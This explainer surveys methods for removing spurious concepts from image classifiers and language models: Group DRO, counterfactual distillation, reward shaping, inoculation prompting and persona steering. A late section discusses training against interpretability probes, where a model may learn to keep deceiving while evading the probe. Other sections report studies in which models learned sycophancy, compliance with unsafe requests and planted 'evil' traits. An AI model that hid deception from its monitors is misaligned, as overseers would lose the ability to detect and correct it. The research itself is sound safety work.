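$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ for the number of images in group $g$. In the first section's table, the ten misclassified images add only one percentage point to the overall error rate, but their own group's error rate is 100%, so Group DRO would concentrate on them. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues trains on all groups at every step and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for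 the images that the network classifies later.

A large network can memorise the training images, which brings every group's loss close to zero, so changing the groups' weights makes little difference. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both Group DRO and ordinary training. Group DRO helped only once they prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or strongly penalising large network weights. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training, which kept the average loss low by fitting the rare group poorly.

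They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups lose more accuracy on new images. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.32 for a group of ten images and 0.05 for one of 490. The small group therefore counts as worse than the large one unless its actual loss is at least 0.27 lower.

### What small groups and wrong labels do

Neither DFR nor Group DRO can add information about a group. Eight unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark can't represent all such faces, however heavily they are weighted. The smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' three datasets had between 56 and 1,521 training examples. If a group is empty, DFR has no images to sample from it, and Group DRO has no loss to give more weight.

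Additional spurious concepts make the groups even smaller. Three yes-or-no concepts and two classes give 16 groups. If each concept independently matches the class in 98% of images, all three point to the wrong class in only eight images per million.

Both methods can use group labels from explanations, such as those that SpRAy produces by clustering heatmaps. DFR needs labels only for the images from which it builds the balanced set, while Group DRO needs them for the whole training set. Errors in the rare groups can undo much of the balancing. For the watermarked portraits, only a fifth of the images in SpRAy's group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark belonged there, as did seven of the 12 in its group of smiling faces with a faint watermark. If a balanced set contained 12 random images from each of SpRAy's four groups, an average of about 17 of the 24 smiling faces would have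 an opaque watermark, but only two or three of the 24 unsmiling ones would. The watermark would still match the smile in about 80% of this set, compared with 98% of the original data.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels and creates new images for the rare groups. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it with microscope images of ovarian follicles. It requires a trained classifier, its training data, a program that generates counterfactual images, and a teacher, who may be a person or another network. It works as follows:

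1. For each training image, the program generates a similar image for which the classifier changes its answer.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has, the new image is a "true counterfactual", and the program discards it.
4. If it hasn't, the image is a "false counterfactual", and the program adds it to the training data with the original image's label.
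5. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

The 2023 version also kept the true counterfactuals and labeled them with the new class. Delzer and Bender discard them because most of them fall into groups that are already large.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate an opaque watermark with smiling. It correctly classifies a faintly watermarked portrait of an unsmiling woman. The program then makes the watermark opaque without changing her mouth, and the classifier's answer changes to "smiling". The teacher sees that she still isn't smiling, so the new portrait is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". It belongs to the group of unsmiling faces with opaque watermarks, which had only eight training images. If each of the 392 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark produced one such image, the group would grow to 400.

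The two-number classifier shows how training on the new images corrects the weights. Let class A be "smiling", so the portrait has activations (−1, 0) and an output of −1. Raising the watermark activation slightly above 0.5 makes the output positive. The new image is labeled "not smiling", and the classifier can match that label only if the watermark's weight falls below 2. An image that barely crosses the boundary requires only a small reduction, so the process may need several rounds. An image with a full watermark, (−1, 1), requires a weight below 1, which is low enough to classify all four groups correctly. Delzer and Bender used a single round because they expected little benefit from more rounds.

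CFKD explains the classifier through altered images and relies on a teacher instead of a CAV to identify the misleading concept. Nobody has to name the concept or find its direction. The teacher only has to know whether the woman is smiling, and can judge this without knowing that watermarks are a problem.

The method also works when a group is empty, because it makes every new image by altering one from another group. Bender and colleagues found that it still worked on watermarked portraits and synthetic squares when the spurious concept predicted the class perfectly. The generator must be able to combine features it has never seen together, such as an unsmiling mouth and an opaque watermark. This could be much more difficult if the concept is harder to separate from the class.

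### Feedback accuracy and the teacher

After each round, one has to decide whether the classifier has improved. Since the validation images usually share the bias, Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If 30 of 200 counterfactuals change the smile and the others change only the watermark, feedback accuracy is 15%. This accuracy rises as the classifier relies more on the mouth, because the program then has to alter the mouth to change the classifier's answer.

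Feedback accuracy can be measured without group labels, but it can't reveal the teacher's own mistakes. A teacher who wrongly thinks that follicle size determines the stage of growth would accept changes in size, and feedback accuracy could approach 100% while the network still relied on size. Feedback accuracy would also be too high if the program kept missing one of the classifier's misleading cues.

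Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the synthetic squares. The classifier improved when the teacher was a person, a network trained on unbiased data, or a program that used masks of the valid features. When the teacher decided at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so generating more images was not enough to improve it.

Most of their other experiments used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher. This makes large tests practical, but anyone who had such a network could use it instead of the faulty one. The teacher may also pass on knowledge that has nothing to do with the spurious concept. CFKD improved classifiers even when the planted concept did not correlate with the class, which Bender and colleagues attribute to other, unknown spurious concepts. Another possible reason is that the teacher had been trained on more data.

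Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 training and validation images. A human teacher would need about five and a half hours to judge all 4,000 at five seconds each.

This approach also depends on the generated images, because an almost invisible change can alter a classifier's answer without showing what the classifier relies on. The generator that Bender and colleagues use, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), therefore keeps its images realistic with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier and is designed to change only one feature per image. It blocks the features it has already changed when it generates further counterfactuals of the same image.

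CFKD raised average group accuracy on tissue images from 55.3% to 78.7% when SCE generated the counterfactuals, but did not raise it with any of three other generators. On another version of the tissue data, CFKD with SCE brought no improvement. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because the counterfactuals looked plausible and there were no correct ones to compare them with.

### Counterfactuals from a dictionary of concepts

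SCE is slow because it searches for each image separately through many gradient steps. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replace the search with one step along a concept direction. Their method, DiDAE, uses a frozen foundation model that turns an image into activations $z$, and a dictionary of directions $v_k$ in the space of these activations. A sparse autoencoder can supply the dictionary. So can labelled concepts, or the directions along which the activations vary most. If $c_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image, the edit is

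$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k$$

where $c'_k$ is the largest or smallest amount found in the validation images. A diffusion model then generates an image from $z'$ that otherwise resembles the original. To decide whether to increase or decrease the concept, the program approximates the classifier by a linear function of $z$ and picks the side that moves the output towards the other class.

Each image now comes with the direction that produced it, so the teacher can judge each direction once, using a collage of image pairs that show the edit's before and after. If two directions produce 500 images each, the teacher makes two decisions instead of 1,000.

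The table compares DiDAE with SCE on one graphics processor. "Gain" is how much CFKD closes the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100%, so raising that accuracy from 50% to 75% is a gain of 50%.

| Data | Images per second, DiDAE | Images per second, SCE | Gain, DiDAE | Gain, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| Blond portraits | 14.3 | 0.02 | 35.5% | 23.4% |
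| Tissue images | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35.0% | 22.2% |

At these speeds, generating 2,000 portraits takes about 28 hours with SCE and a little over two minutes with DiDAE, not counting the time to train the generators. The advantage in gain is clearest for the portraits. For tissue images, DiDAE's gain varied by about ten points between runs, and SCE had only one run. For the squares and portraits, Bender, Kunz and colleagues built the dictionary from labelled concepts, including the spurious one, so these results relied on concept labels. But on the squares, a dictionary built without labels did almost as well. Judging whole directions instead of single images made no real difference on the squares, but reduced the gain on portraits from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions there were less cleanly separated.

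With DiDAE, CFKD also did better than projecting the spurious direction out of the activations. For a linear classifier on the foundation model's activations, CFKD's gain on portraits was 70.6%, compared with 22.6% for the projection. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute the difference to redundant directions that remain after the projection, whereas training on the new images makes the classifier ignore the concept wherever it appears.

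The dictionary can also reveal a spurious concept that nobody has named. The program selects the few directions that best predict the classifier's output, edits images along them, and counts how often the real classifier's prediction changes. It also checks that each new image contains more or less of the concept, as intended, and counts only the edits that pass. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, one direction changed the linear approximation's prediction for 309 images, but only four of these changes passed the check. The direction for water jets, which the researchers had deliberately made misleading, passed it 92 times and ranked first.

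On ordinary ImageNet pictures of freight and passenger cars, the method found one known cue, graffiti, and one new cue, a view along rail tracks. Correcting the classifier for the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. That is a small improvement on few images, since the original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test pictures with tracks. Many of the edits changed the whole scene instead of only adding or removing tracks, so it is harder to tell exactly which cue the classifier had used.

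### What the corrections require

The table compares these methods with two from earlier sections, projecting out a concept and penalising concept sensitivity. The computing times come mainly from Delzer and Bender's experiments, most of which used 800 training images.

| Method | Labels | Generative model | Expert's time | Computation | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | groups, for a balanced set | no | labelling | a few passes through a small set | a small set, preferably new |
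| Group DRO | groups, for all images | no | labelling | up to two hours | all |
| Projection | concept, for a sample | no | labelling | one or two minutes per setting | only for optional fine-tuning |
| Sensitivity penalty | concept, for a sample | no | labelling | sometimes over 200 passes per setting | for fine-tuning |
| CFKD with SCE | classes only | yes | judging each new image | the most of all | for generating images and fine-tuning |
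| CFKD with DiDAE | depends on the dictionary | yes, plus a dictionary | judging each direction | fast once the generator exists | for generating images and fine-tuning |

Projection and the sensitivity penalty take longer than a single run suggests, because one has to try many layers and settings. Choosing among them also requires group labels for the validation images. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of the two rare groups. A network that guesses on these four images gets all of them right one time in sixteen, so a search over dozens of settings could easily select one that was just lucky. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings to try, and feedback accuracy avoids the problem because the teacher can judge as many new images as the generator produces.

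Limited access to data can rule out some methods. A hospital that receives a finished classifier without its training images could collect some labelled images, compute a CAV and insert a projection. It could also retrain the last layer with DFR if it had examples of every group. CFKD needs images to alter, and usually many more to train the generator. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that 1,000 tissue images were too few to train a usable generator from scratch, so they started from one already trained on other tissue images. For ordinary photographs, they provide a trained generator, and a public dictionary exists, so users don't have to train either.

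## Controlling which concepts a language model learns in fine-tuning

Language models also learn misleading cues from their training data. Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person or another model has chosen the answer they prefer in each pair. The pairs don't include the reason for the choice. If the preferred answers are more accurate but also have more bold text and more praise for the user, the model may learn all three.

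A model can learn a trait that no reader would find in the data. In "subliminal learning", researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait and have it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers takes on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifts the student's activations more and more along the direction that produces the trait in the teacher. When the numbers came from a neutral teacher, the similarity between the shift and this direction stayed at about 0.1.

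### Predicting what preference training will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to use a preference dataset to predict what a model would learn from it. They used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Because a single behaviour is often spread over many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters.

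Their dataset-wide method looks for topics on which the preferred answers express a cluster more, or less, than the rejected ones. It has four steps:

1. The program sorts the pairs into 512 topics by the features active in either answer. It ignores which answer was preferred, because otherwise the topics would already contain the effect it is looking for.
2. For each pair and each cluster, it takes the share of the cluster's features that are active in the preferred answer and subtracts the share active in the rejected one. A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of the answer's tokens.
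3. It averages these differences within each topic and subtracts the average over all other topics. This matters because preferred answers may simply be longer, and longer answers can activate more features of every kind.
4. It keeps a result only if two halves of the data agree on its sign.

Suppose a cluster has ten features related to refusing a request. If two are active in the preferred answer and seven in the rejected one, the difference is (2 − 7)/10 = −0.5. If the difference averages −0.5 for dangerous requests and 0 for other requests, the model will probably learn to refuse dangerous requests less often.

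A second, prompt-specific method selects prompts that strongly activate some cluster, such as speculative questions about physics, and tests how their preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The dataset-wide predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes across clusters ($R^2$ = 0.9). The prompt-specific method had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The researchers expected this lower figure because many of the prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same kind of features that had predicted them, so the tests don't show how visible the changes are to users.

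Other results suggest that some of the concepts a model learns in fine-tuning are visible in the training data. The dataset-wide method found examples that reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after training the model did worse on two safety benchmarks. The prompt-specific method found flattering answers to physics questions and links to resources on sensitive topics. When the trained model gave such links, they almost never led to real pages. These findings fit the view of Peng and colleagues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of.

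### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Preference training can be described with a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

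Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If part of the reward comes from an unwanted concept $u$, one can measure how strongly an answer expresses the concept with a score $s_u(x, y)$ and train on

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s_u(x, y)$$

The score can come from an autoencoder feature, from the projection of the activations onto a CAV, or from a linear probe.

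In an example with $\beta = 1$, the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The first has a reward advantage of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from being more accurate and 1.0 from flattering the user. After ordinary training, the odds in favour of the first answer are $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, so the model gives it about 82% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, flattery no longer adds to the advantage, which falls to 0.5. The odds fall to $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the model still favours the more accurate answer, giving it about 62% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the odds would be $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the model would favour the less accurate answer because it flatters less.

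The correction with $\lambda = 1$ removes only what preference training would have added. If the original model already flatters users, the fine-tuned model will still flatter them.

Bhalla and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without computing a reward first. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and $\Delta s_u$ the difference between their concept scores. The corrected loss for a pair is

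$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\, \Delta_\theta + \lambda\, \Delta s_u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

How strongly training pushes the model towards the preferred answer is proportional to $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the expression in brackets. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 without the correction and 0.27 with a correction of $\lambda\, \Delta s_u = 1$. The model learns less from the pair because the correction already attributes part of the preference to flattery.

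The theory treats the reward as a sum of independent concepts, but real concepts often occur together. If answers with bold text usually also contain emoji, a score for bold text will partly measure emoji, and subtracting that score from the reward will discourage both.

### Four places to intervene

Subtracting the score directly is called reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues argue that three other interventions amount to the same thing.

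Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual words, in which the concept explains why one answer is preferred to another. The concept then no longer predicts which answer is better in the remaining data.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the answers unchanged. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they included an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, still in capital letters. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

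However, the instruction has to work on the model before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to produce harmful advice often failed, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. Asking it to play a villainous adviser worked better.

The fourth intervention, steering during training, adds the concept's direction to the model's activations while it learns. In the theory, this makes answers that express the concept more likely from the start, so the weights don't have to change to produce them.

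### Planted traits and where filtering fails

To test all four, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins in explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised answers to show the trait. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new pairs where only the preferred answer showed it. This was enough for the model to learn each trait. For example, it mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a set of reasoning tests.

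Reward shaping, inoculation prompting and steering during training all reduced the traits substantially, though some traits more than others. Filtering, which excluded single words with a high score for the trait from training, was less reliable. Filtering whole examples would have been a trivial test, because removing every planted example restores the original dataset.

On separate test prompts, the detectors recognised answers with each trait almost perfectly, so they were not the problem. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases, were 0.96 or more, where 1 is perfect. One or two very formal words are enough to identify a formal answer, but deleting those words leaves many others from which the model can learn formality. The goblin trait is easier to filter because it consists of a particular word.

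### Formatting, refusals and rarer behaviours

Formatting is just as easy to locate as goblins, and there filtering words was among the best methods. Training on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement. They measured what share of the increase each method undid:

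$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rate after ordinary DPO} - \text{rate after corrected DPO}}{\text{rate after ordinary DPO} - \text{rate before DPO}}$$

If DPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 20% to 60% and a correction brought it down to 30%, recovery would be 75%.

Filtering words and reward shaping came closest to the original rates, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But nearly every method also reduced formatting it didn't target. For instance, a linear probe for bold text acted more like a probe for elaborate style. Autoencoder features had smaller side effects, probably because they divide style into narrower concepts, but they removed less of the formatting they targeted. If separate features represent bold text in web pages and in scientific documents, suppressing one leaves the other active.

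A developer who wants a plainer style may not mind losing emoji along with bold text. Refusals need more precision, because a model should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound alarming. Preference training had made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests less often. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made them refuse more harmful requests again without also refusing more harmless ones. A larger $\lambda$ can also push a model further than the data alone would, whereas filtering can only prevent it from learning something. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and Bhalla and colleagues left it out of these results.

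The behaviours found by the prompt-specific method were harder to change. Of the four targeted for suppression, only the invented links decreased by a statistically significant amount. Filtering the matching preference pairs did not stop another of the four, writing fan fiction with questionable content. The supervised fine-tuning data was later found to contain a much larger group of such examples.

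Reward shaping had only a limited effect on flattery. The model already scored high on tests of sycophancy before preference training, which raised the scores only slightly. Reward shaping returned them to about the earlier level, as the theory predicts for $\lambda = 1$. Much larger values of $\lambda$ lowered accuracy on other tasks without reducing flattery further. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that Dolci contains too few examples that differ in flattery for the correction to act on. Making the model more playful was much easier, but its accuracy on other tasks fell roughly in proportion to $\lambda$.

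### Steering during training

Steering during training comes from work on persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, or "evil". To compute one, researchers have a language model answer questions with and without the trait, then compute the pattern CAV from the two sets of answers. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations can suppress the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

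Chen and colleagues also used it the other way round. During fine-tuning on data that would teach the model a bad trait, they added the vector to the activations $h$ of one layer:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

Researchers added a trait's vector to the model during training and removed it afterward. The model then showed less of that trait than one trained without the vector. In a follow-up, Chen and Andy Arditi recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

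Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during training makes the model less evil than it would be if trained without the vector. Let $a$ be the amount of the trait in the model's own activations, starting at 0, and suppose the training answers require an amount of 1. If the vector adds $\epsilon$, the model's error is $(a + \epsilon - 1)^2$, so training moves $a$ towards $1 - \epsilon$ instead of 1.

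| Strength $\epsilon$ | Error at the start | Trait after training, vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |

At a strength of 1, the vector produces exactly as much of the trait as the answers show, so the model has nothing to learn. At higher strengths, it produces too much, and training pushes the model away from the trait.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found this reversal in real models. Its main case was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on "evil" answers. Without protection, the gradient pushed the activations further along the "evil" vector, but it pushed them back when the vector was added. The table shows how evil another language model rated the models' answers after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

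| Training data | No protection | Steering during training | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Extremely evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the vector's direction matters. Steering and inoculation prompting differed most when the model was already evil. When a model already trained on the extreme answers was trained on them further, its score was 61 points lower with steering than without. With inoculation prompting, the difference was 0.7 points. The inoculation prompt in these experiments was chosen at random from three. A single fixed prompt protects better, but still removes much less of an existing trait than steering.

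These results only partly support the theory that all four interventions explain the concept away. Inoculation prompts made the evil answers more likely during training, as the theory requires. But steering could make those answers less likely at strengths that protected the model, as it did at a strength of 3 in the small example. The reversed push is also only a partial explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the vector, steering protected the model less well, but inoculation prompting worked as before.

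Both methods also stopped the model from fully learning harmless traits. When every answer in the training data was in capital letters, the model trained without either method wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation prompting. Stronger settings almost completely blocked both the evil behavior and the capitals.

Steering during fine-tuning can change a model's safety even when it preserves the model's knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on answers with made-up facts, while adding the corresponding vector. MMLU scores hardly changed with the strength of the steering, but the vector for made-up facts had a large effect on refusals. At the highest strength, the share of harmful requests in one benchmark that succeeded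 fell from 61% to 22% in one model, from 72% to 4% in another and from 91% to 6% in the third. The score for made-up facts fell much less and was still 70% or more in every model.

This welcome side effect may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning, since the made-up answers had weakened refusals. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and differed between benchmarks. In the largest model, compliance with harmful requests did not change on one benchmark but rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

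### Ignoring the layout of clinical notes

Concept-guided fine-tuning can also improve classifiers. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) used a hospital's discharge notes to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days. Such notes contain line breaks, section markers and placeholders for deleted names, which can correlate with the outcome even though they don't describe the patient's health.

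CAST switches off unwanted autoencoder features, as SHIFT does. It does this before fine-tuning the later layers, so they have to learn the task without these features, whereas SHIFT edits a finished classifier. A language model judged each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most. CAST removes a feature only if the language model labeled it both an artifact and unrelated to mortality in three separate runs. No clinician checked the choices.

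The data consisted of 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients. Only about 1,830 notes were followed by a death, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 96% of the time. Mu and Chen therefore report F1 and AUROC instead of accuracy. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (the first number in each cell) with CAST (the second) for two medical language models, using one of the three types of autoencoder Mu and Chen tried.

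| Model and edited layer | F1, standard threshold | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.255 / 0.284 | 0.261 / 0.270 | 0.825 / 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.260 / 0.296 | 0.294 / 0.300 | 0.832 / 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.203 / 0.304 | 0.279 / 0.309 | 0.856 / 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.176 / 0.279 | 0.329 / 0.341 | 0.867 / 0.874 |

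The large gains in the first column come partly from the choice of threshold. The standard threshold, under which a model predicts death when the estimated probability exceeds 50%, worked poorly for the ordinary models. When Mu and Chen chose each model's threshold on validation data, the gains shrank and none was statistically significant. The gains in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, were significant in three of the four rows.

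CAST also had a higher F1 at the standard threshold and a higher AUROC than two other methods that used the same autoencoder features without fine-tuning the language model. A simpler method, deleting the artifacts from the text before training, did slightly better than CAST for ClinicalBERT and worse for Clinical-Longformer when thresholds were tuned. GPT-4, a much larger general model, reached an F1 of 0.324 without training on the task.

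In a separate test with ClinicalBERT, removing artifact features improved the predictions, but removing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

The study was motivated by the concern that such models may fail at other hospitals, but it provides little evidence about this. Mu and Chen also tested the models on 42,548 notes from an older database, where CAST raised F1 from 0.222 to 0.323 in one setting but lowered it from 0.297 to 0.293 in another. Those notes came from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen say that this was not a test of distribution shift. They had also used notes from the older database to train the autoencoders.

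### The dispute over training against detectors

Several of these methods use a concept detector in training, which some AI safety researchers think is dangerous. They argue that a detector is most valuable as an independent check. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving but represent deception in a way that the probe misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues more generally that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

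In image models, training can get around a penalty by moving a concept to another direction. Bhalla and colleagues saw signs of this in language models when they used steering to strengthen refusals. They first applied the steering to the preferred answers. After training, adding the refusal direction had less effect than before, and recomputing the direction from the trained model only partly restored the effect. The data rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the model had apparently learned to comply despite the steering. They then applied the steering to the rejected answers, some of which were refusals. Adding the refusal direction accounted for those refusals, so training put less pressure on the model to unlearn them. This worked better, and the direction remained usable.

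Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* turns this difference into a general principle, "not fighting backprop". Goodfire develops interpretability methods, and its researchers took part in the studies by Bhalla and colleagues and Grant and colleagues, so the company has a stake in the dispute. It concedes that a model trained directly against a probe will learn to fool the probe, and that removing a concept's direction from the gradient fails if the data still require the concept. It claims that training can avoid these failures if the model has another way to do well on the data.

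*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes one such method, which uses probes to detect made-up facts and rewards the model for retracting or correcting them. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can influence the reward only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise. But Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model's own activations.

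*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports mixed results from using probes in training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on toxic text with a penalty based on a probe, toxicity rose slightly less than without the penalty, but simpler methods worked just as well, and the model partly evaded the probe. Preference training guided by a probe went better, and other probes not used in the training remained accurate. Such probes became much less accurate when an ordinary toxicity classifier guided the training, so avoiding probes during training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working. New probes trained afterwards were accurate in every case, so the information about toxicity was still there in a simple form. That is useful for monitoring, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic thoughts or only toxic text.

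*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' objection to the straightforward version of this training, but argues that the human brain does something similar. People can feel rewarded just by believing that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward seems to depend on internal representations as well as on what a person sees.

Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Tools for training have to take little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can take much longer. The more the two sets of tools have in common, the less independent the test would be. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and all of them might fail on a model that learned to violate it.

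## How the methods compare in the same tests

Papers that introduce a correction usually compare it with a few others on datasets chosen for that paper, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same biased networks. Two of them, DFR and Group DRO, use only group labels, while projection, the sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) and CFKD use explanations. Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally do better. Their scores support this, but parts of the experimental design favour some methods.

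### Five datasets and nine biased networks

The study simulates a hospital with a small, strongly biased set of images. Four of its five datasets come in the symmetric and asymmetric versions described earlier. The spurious concept appears in 98% of one class in the symmetric versions and 50% in the asymmetric versions, and in 2% of the other class in both. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images. The symmetric versions have two minority groups and the asymmetric versions have one. Each group makes up 1% of the images, or eight training images and two validation images.

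The follicle dataset, with 1,507 microscope images, was too small for this treatment, so Delzer and Bender used it unchanged. The layers of cells around the egg determine whether a follicle is growing, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The group with the fewest images, small growing follicles, has 117.

For each of the nine versions, one ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, was trained from random weights, and every correction was applied to it. The test sets have between 1,600 and about 20,000 images, except the follicle set, which has about 150. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent, using correct group labels for the four methods that need them. The last row is calculated from the others.

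| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
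| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
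| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

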